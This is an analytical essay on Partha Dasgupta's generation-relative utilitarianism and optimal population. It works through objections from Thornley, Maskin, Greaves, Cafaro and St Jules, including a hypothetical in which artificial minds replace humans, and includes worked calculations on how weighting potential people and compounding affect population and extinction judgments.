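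The family of three would not agree. Each parent has 4 in every option, so a parent who gives everyone else the same reduced weight ranks the options by the others' total. That total is 9 in b and 12 in c, so the parent prefers c at any positive weight. The first child, using a weight below 1/4, prefers b. A parent must give the first child more weight than the second to prefer b as well. Dasgupta's rule therefore depends on the claims existing people have on one another, and a right to favour oneself would not be enough to support it.

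Maskin notes that under the variant, people would give more weight to their own children than to other people's, so the population would be larger if each family decided separately how many children to have than if the generation decided together. A family deciding separately would give less weight to the burdens its children impose on others.

### Thornley's dilemma

The main target of EJT's post is the view that, other things being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. Dasgupta rejects that view whenever t is above zero, so it isn't obvious that the argument applies to him.

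Suppose we can create either Amy with a well-being of 1 or Bobby with a well-being of 100. Some views permit either choice. Thornley tests these views by adding a third option, creating both at 10, and argues that they then have implausible implications whichever options they permit. Creating Amy alone at 1 is worse for her than creating both, and the only other difference is that creating both adds another good life. Creating both at 10 is far worse for Bobby than creating him alone at 100. If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, then adding the third option makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though the third option is itself wrong.

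Other views require us to choose Bobby over Amy. Thornley objects to what these views imply when we make decisions one after the other. If each decision is optional, we may create Amy and later decline to create Bobby. But if someone ties the decisions together, so that we must create one or the other, creating Amy and not Bobby becomes wrong.

Dasgupta avoids both problems if t is above zero and existing people are made no worse off. The three options are worth t, 100t and 20t, so we should create Bobby whether or not the third option is available. If the decisions come separately, we should create both people. Creating Amy and declining to create Bobby is therefore wrong in either situation.

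The second problem can return if creating someone makes existing people worse off. Suppose that t is 0.1, and that creating Bobby would lower existing people's total well-being by 12, while creating Amy would not affect it. If the decisions are separate, existing people should create Amy, who adds 0.1, and not Bobby, who adds 10 but takes away 12. If the decisions are tied together and stage one groups options by exactly who exists, the answer is still Amy. If stage one groups them by number, it compares ordinary totals of 1 for Amy and 88 for Bobby, so existing people must create Bobby. The repair for a′ thus exposes Dasgupta's theory to Thornley's objection, and without the repair the theory still treats a and a′ differently.

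Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines person-affecting views more broadly, as all those on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when, or in which possible outcomes, that person exists. This definition covers any t below 1. Thornley sketches an argument against all these views, and has some sympathy for it. The argument is that whether someone counts as an existing person can depend on a question of personal identity, and if such questions have no answer except one we stipulate, our obligations can't depend on them. For example, an existing woman might divide into two people, each with half of her brain. If they count as her, their well-being has full weight, but if they count as new people whose existence depends on our choice, it has weight t. At t = 0.05, our answer would change the weight of their well-being by a factor of twenty.

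## What the view implies for a very large future population

Suppose ten billion existing people can either keep a well-being of 100 each or drop to 1 each so that M billion potential people can also live at 1. Dasgupta doesn't work through this case, but his formula applies to it. To the existing people, the first option is worth 1,000 billion and the second 10 + tM billion, so the second is better once M exceeds 990/t.

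| t | Potential people needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 990 billion |
| 0.1 | 9,900 billion |
| 0.05 | 19,800 billion |
| 0.01 | 99,000 billion |

Giving potential people a low weight, t, makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to reach, but only a weight of zero rules it out. Even that protects only existing people, since t makes no difference when both populations consist entirely of potential people.

Scarce resources can stop the choice from arising, but they don't change the ranking. In their paper in Roussos and Bowman's collection, Dasgupta and Beard estimate that the Earth could support about 320 billion people at zero well-being. So 9,900 billion people could never all be alive at once, but they could live in successive generations. Dasgupta and Beard's best population at t = 0.05 is 2.4 billion, half of them adults and half children. With 1.2 billion births per generation, 9,900 billion people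 would take about 8,250 generations, or about 250,000 years at thirty years each. Limited resources cap the size of each generation but not the number of generations, so the view's implications depend heavily on how t applies to people born long after the next generation.

### Whether the weight compounds

Dasgupta applied his theory in 1997 to overlapping generations and in 2016 to an economy with an indefinite future and a finite flow of resources. Both times he found that the theory favours a smaller population than the total view does. As Maskin describes the later model, each generation chooses only the size of the next one and leaves later choices to later people. Each generation still has to decide how much those later people matter.

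Broome's version of the formula gives the same weight, t, to everyone who doesn't yet exist, whether they are our children or people born in a thousand years. But parents might instead take on their children's concerns, including concern for the grandchildren. Grandchildren would then have weight t², great-grandchildren t³, and so on. Dasgupta's remark in 2026 that each generation would "internalize" its descendants' potential well-being fits this second reading slightly better, but it isn't conclusive.

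Suppose every generation has the same total well-being, and count that total as one unit. If the weight t is read as applying once, a thousand later generations are worth 1,000t. If it is read as compounding, all later generations together are worth at most t/(1 − t), however many there are.

| t | 1,000 later generations, weight applied once | All later generations, weight compounding |
|---|---|---|
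| 0.5 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |

If t = 0.05 is applied only once, a very long future still matters far more than the present. If the discount compounds with each generation, the whole future matters only about a twentieth as much as the people now alive, and nearly all of that weight comes from the next generation.

A weight of 0.05 that compounds every thirty years amounts to discounting the future at about 10 per cent a year. In *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019), Dasgupta lists the rates at which three economists discounted future well-being in their work on climate change. William Cline used zero, Nicholas Stern 0.1 per cent and William Nordhaus 3 per cent. Even Nordhaus's rate gives people thirty years from now about 40 per cent of our weight. The comparison isn't exact, since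 these rates apply to everyone at a later date, whereas Dasgupta's reasons for t concern only people whose existence is open to choice.

Applying the weight only once causes a different problem. If the future has no end, the sum of later well-being can be infinite, and multiplying it by t leaves it infinite. Economists can still compare some endless futures by adding up well-being to each date and checking which total stays higher from some date onwards. By that test, if the existing people gave up 990 billion units of well-being to raise every later generation's total by one billion, the weighted gains would exceed the sacrifice after 19,800 generations at t = 0.05. With compounding, they never would, because they would total only about 0.05 billion.

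Compounding also makes successive generations agree on how much our grandchildren count relative to our children. We would give our grandchildren a twentieth of the weight we give our children, and our children would give them a twentieth of the weight they give themselves. If the weight applies only once, we count our children and grandchildren equally, but our children will count themselves twenty times as much as the children they might have, so they may have fewer children than we hoped.

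### A population that replaces itself

Dasgupta and Beard's world of exact replacement is a special case, in which the number of adults happens to be such that the best choice for them is to have an equal number of children. Each newcomer takes consumption from everyone else. Half of the people who lose are adults with full weight and half are potential children with weight t, so the average weight of a loss is (1 + t)/2. The newcomer's own well-being has weight t. The two balance when

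U(C) = [(1 + t)/2t]·C·U′(C).

With the well-being function they use, the best consumption is 1 + (1 + t)/2t times the level at which well-being is zero. At t = 0.05 that factor is 11.5, which gives their figure of 17,250 dollars a year. The formula doesn't include the planet's productivity, so in their model a richer biosphere would support more people at the best standard of living without raising that standard.

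The number of adults only happens to be right, and this matters if the rule is applied to one generation after another. Dasgupta and Beard don't apply it that way, but with their figures the result is strange. If the adults are 1 per cent too numerous, they should have about 5 per cent fewer children than the stationary number. Those children would have more to share, so they should have about 22 per cent more children than the stationary number. This third generation would be so crowded that it should have no children at all. In this version of the model, small departures from the stationary number die away only if t is above 0.2, which is higher than any of the weights Dasgupta uses in the book.

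The extinction at the end of this sequence is partly an artefact of assuming that adults consider only the years they share with their children. But it helps explain why Maskin wants a different account of how generations respond to one another. Dasgupta treats their choices as a Nash equilibrium, in which each generation does the best it can, taking the others' choices as given. Maskin objects that if we had more children, later generations would probably choose differently. He recommends subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each generation expects its successors to choose what is best for them in whatever situation they inherit.

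Maskin seems right about this, since a generation that chooses how many children to have also determines how crowded those children's world will be. It is less clear whether foresight would lead to more or fewer births. If extra children now mean fewer grandchildren, the answer depends partly on how much weight grandchildren get, and therefore on whether t compounds.

In the encyclopedia entry, which he revised in 2023, Dasgupta still uses a Nash equilibrium between successive decision-makers. They decide how much to save for a population of fixed size, discounting at a constant rate. Maskin's objection has little force there, because each decision-maker wants to do what the earlier ones planned. It has more force when generations disagree about how many people there should be.

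### How many people at one time

Cafaro writes in *What is the optimal human population?*, an article for the Overpopulation Project, that the 2019 book puts the best world population at 0.5 to 5 billion. The range reflects uncertainty about the biosphere, how much weight to give future people, and the balance between population size and consumption.

The book also reprints a paper by Partha and Aisha Dasgupta with a better-known figure of 3.5 billion people, which doesn't depend on t. The Dasguptas start with a world output of 110 trillion dollars and an ecological footprint about 60 per cent above what the planet can sustain, which suggests a sustainable output of roughly 70 trillion. They choose 20,000 dollars a year as a desirable income because surveys in rich countries show no statistical link between income and happiness above that level. Dividing 70 trillion by 20,000 gives 3.5 billion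 people. At 10,000 dollars each, the planet could support 7 billion.

That division assumes sustainable output stays at 70 trillion dollars however many people work. In the paper with Beard, a smaller workforce produces less. With the paper's figures, an income of 20,000 dollars would be possible for only about 2 billion people.

Dasgupta and Beard describe their data as "utterly crude", and their result is sensitive to nearly all of it. The table below changes one assumption at a time while keeping t at 0.05. It starts from 2.6 billion instead of their 2.4 billion because they round an intermediate figure down.

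| Assumption changed | Best consumption per person (dollars a year) | Best world population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,250 | 2.6 billion |
| Footprint of 1.7 Earths instead of 1.5 | 17,250 | 2.1 billion |
| Output independent of the number of workers | 17,250 | 4.5 billion |
| Zero well-being at 750 dollars instead of 1,500 | 8,625 | 10.6 billion |
| Zero well-being at 3,000 dollars | 34,500 | 0.7 billion |
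| Extra consumption loses value more slowly (σ = 0.5 instead of 1) | about 58,600 | 0.2 billion |

The footprint matters least here, although it attracts the most attention. The last row is more worrying because σ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is only roughly known. Dasgupta and Beard say that their value of 1 is at the upper end of empirical estimates and that they chose it for ease of calculation. A lower value in that range would make the best population smaller, perhaps very much smaller, so the model doesn't give much support to any particular population size.

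Dasgupta and Beard themselves raise another difficulty. If richer and poorer families applied the same theory with the same zero point for well-being, richer families should have more children, since extra resources should go into extra people. But poorer families tend to have more. Either parents are making the wrong choices or the model leaves out something that matters ethically.

Cafaro accepts the case for a smaller population but criticises Dasgupta's model for treating the biosphere as a resource for human use. He calculates that setting aside half of the Earth for other species would halve the range, to 0.25 to 2.5 billion people. This is correct in the model, because half the natural resources can support half as many people at the same standard of living. When Cafaro queried him, Dasgupta explained that he had deliberately made minimal assumptions, to show that we should limit our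 numbers even if we care only about human beings.

The later estimates depend on similar assumptions. Cafaro reports a revised figure of 1.8 billion, which the Dasguptas reached by basing each person's environmental impact on what they produce, not what they consume. In *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?*, Dasgupta (2024) compares humanity's demand on nature with the rate at which nature can meet it. Demand is population times output per head, divided by α, the efficiency with which we turn nature's goods into output. If α doubled, twice as many people could live at the same standard with no increase in demand, so an estimate that holds technology fixed can become outdated.

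In *Climate change and optimum population* (2017), the philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a problem for arguments that rely on yearly rates. Peak warming depends almost entirely on the total carbon we ever emit. If half as many people took twice as long to emit the same total, the peak would be the same. Greaves thinks a smaller population would probably still help, because it might reduce total emissions and would give people more time to adapt. But people also do the research that leads to cleaner technology, so we can't assume technical progress would be as fast with fewer people.

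Greaves also points out that a smaller population at any one time might lead to more or fewer people over all time. A world of 2.4 billion people would contain as many lives as a world of 80 billion if it lasted 33 times as long. We therefore can't tell from Dasgupta's estimates whether the human future should contain many lives or few.

Dasgupta and Beard hold the state of the biosphere fixed, so exceeding the best population by a little does only a little harm. *Optimal Population and Sustainable Growth Under Environmental Constraints* (2025) instead models a society that can pay to reduce pollution. Population growth slows as pollution rises, and collapses beyond a critical threshold. Near such a threshold, a small excess could be disastrous, which is a reason to leave a margin of safety whatever the value of t.

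### What extinction would take from us

Dasgupta's account of human extinction depends much less on numbers. In *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, a Literary Hub extract from his 2026 book *On Natural Capital*, he accepts that extinction would mean the loss of all the lives that people could have lived. But he finds it "cold and impersonal" to assess that loss only by adding up the well-being in those lives, and he looks for a more personal reason to regret extinction.

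Dasgupta draws on *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell's book about nuclear war. Schell distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the cancellation of all future generations, and argued that the second would also be a loss to people alive now. Artists, for example, assume that future people will see their work, and if there will be no such people, the work loses some of its point now.

Dasgupta thinks this argument needs to cover more than art and science. Most of us don't produce great works, and those who do can leave it to other people to raise the next generation. If nobody wanted children for their own sake, everyone might leave it to others, and there would be no next generation. So he turns to what parents pass on within a family, such as values, rituals and stories about the grandparents. Children can keep these going after their parents die, which gives each family its own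 reason to continue.

From this he concludes that each generation is a trustee of the assets it inherits, including natural and cultural ones. It received them on the understanding that it would pass them on, and it offers them to its successors on similar terms, though each generation may modify them. Dasgupta writes in the abstract of his 2016 paper that generation-relative utilitarianism itself leads to this view.

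The language of understandings and offers is surprising from someone who argued in 1997 that potential people can't be parties to a contract. It makes more sense if we owe the duty to have successors mainly to our predecessors, who did exist. Our duties to the next generation would then begin with the people we actually create.

A trustee has to look after the estate and hand it on, but doesn't have to find as many heirs as possible. Schell's loss doesn't grow in proportion to the number of future people either. An artist who learns that humanity will last another million years, rather than another hundred thousand, has little reason to value today's work ten times as much. On the total view, however, the longer future is worth ten times as much if each century is equally good.

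Dasgupta says that trusteeship and the sum are compatible, and his formula still counts potential people at weight t. Whether the devaluation of existing lives (Schell's loss) or the loss of future lives matters more depends on whether that weight compounds with each generation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction would make each of eight billion existing people lose 10 units through this devaluation, or 80 billion in all. It would also prevent a thousand generations of eight billion people at a well-being of 50. If t = 0.05 is applied once, those future lives are worth 20,000 billion, far more than Schell's loss. If the weight compounds, they are worth about 21 billion, and Schell's loss is larger. Trusteeship therefore explains most of what is bad about extinction only if the weight compounds or is very close to zero.

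Schell's argument also depends on people caring about their successors, since a generation indifferent to them would lose nothing by being the last. Dasgupta could reply that such people would be failing as trustees, but then the duty to pass things on can't rest entirely on what they would lose through extinction.

### St Jules's two cases

Michael St Jules applies the two-stage procedure to large populations, grouping outcomes by number of people at stage one and setting t to zero at stage two. His first case has a million existing people and three possible worlds.

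| World | The original million | Extra people | Ordinary total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | none | 100 million |
| A+ | 101 each | 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 3 each | 99 million at 3 | 300 million |

A+ and Z contain equally many people, so stage one eliminates A+ because its total is lower. The original million then prefer A, where they have 100 each, to Z, where they have 3 each. Under Dasgupta's formula, A is worth 100 million and Z is worth (3 + 297t) million, so A is better only if t is below 97/297, or about 0.33. All the weights in the 2019 book are below this threshold.

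In the other case, artificial minds replace humans. In A, eight billion existing humans and a trillion future humans have a well-being of 1,000 each. In A+, these humans have 2,000 each, and ten trillion artificial minds serve them with a well-being of 1 each. In B, someone kills the eight billion existing humans early, which leaves them with 10 each. The future humans are never born, and eleven trillion artificial minds have 10,000 each.

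A+ and B again contain equally many people, and stage one drops A+ because B has a far larger total. St Jules's version then chooses A over B, since the existing humans have 1,000 each in A and only 10 each in B. Dasgupta's original procedure groups outcomes by exactly who exists, so it would not remove A+, because a trillion of the people in A+ are humans who never live in B. If the existing humans gave no weight to anyone else, they would then choose A+, which gives them 2,000 each.

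Even a very small positive t makes B better than A, although B is worse for the humans. In trillions of units, A is worth 8 + 1,000t and B is worth 0.08 + 110,000t, so B is better whenever t is above 7.92/109,000, or about 0.00007. At t = 0.05, A is worth 58 and B about 5,500. Keeping A+ as an option does very little to protect the humans, because B is also better than A+ once t is above about 0.00015.

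Compounding could make it better to keep the humans alive, but only if the others live late enough. Suppose the choice is between A and B, and everyone outside the original eight billion lives in a single later generation. At t = 0.05, if that generation is the third after ours, its weight is 0.000125 and replacement is still better. If it is the fourth, its weight is about 0.000006 and keeping the humans alive is better. It is hard to believe that the case for killing eight billion people could depend on a delay of one generation.

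St Jules's weight of zero for potential people avoids this result, but it also ignores those whose lives would be bad. He would therefore modify the theory to count bad lives against an outcome without counting good ones in its favour.

The formula ranks outcomes by well-being, not by whether anyone's rights were violated. Each human killed early counts as a loss of 990 units, the same as if an unpreventable illness had caused the loss. Someone who accepts Dasgupta's formula can still hold that existing people have a right not to be killed, and that no amount of well-being for potential people overrides it. But that right would have to come from outside the formula, because however small a positive weight potential people's well-being receives, enough potential people will outweigh the loss to existing people.
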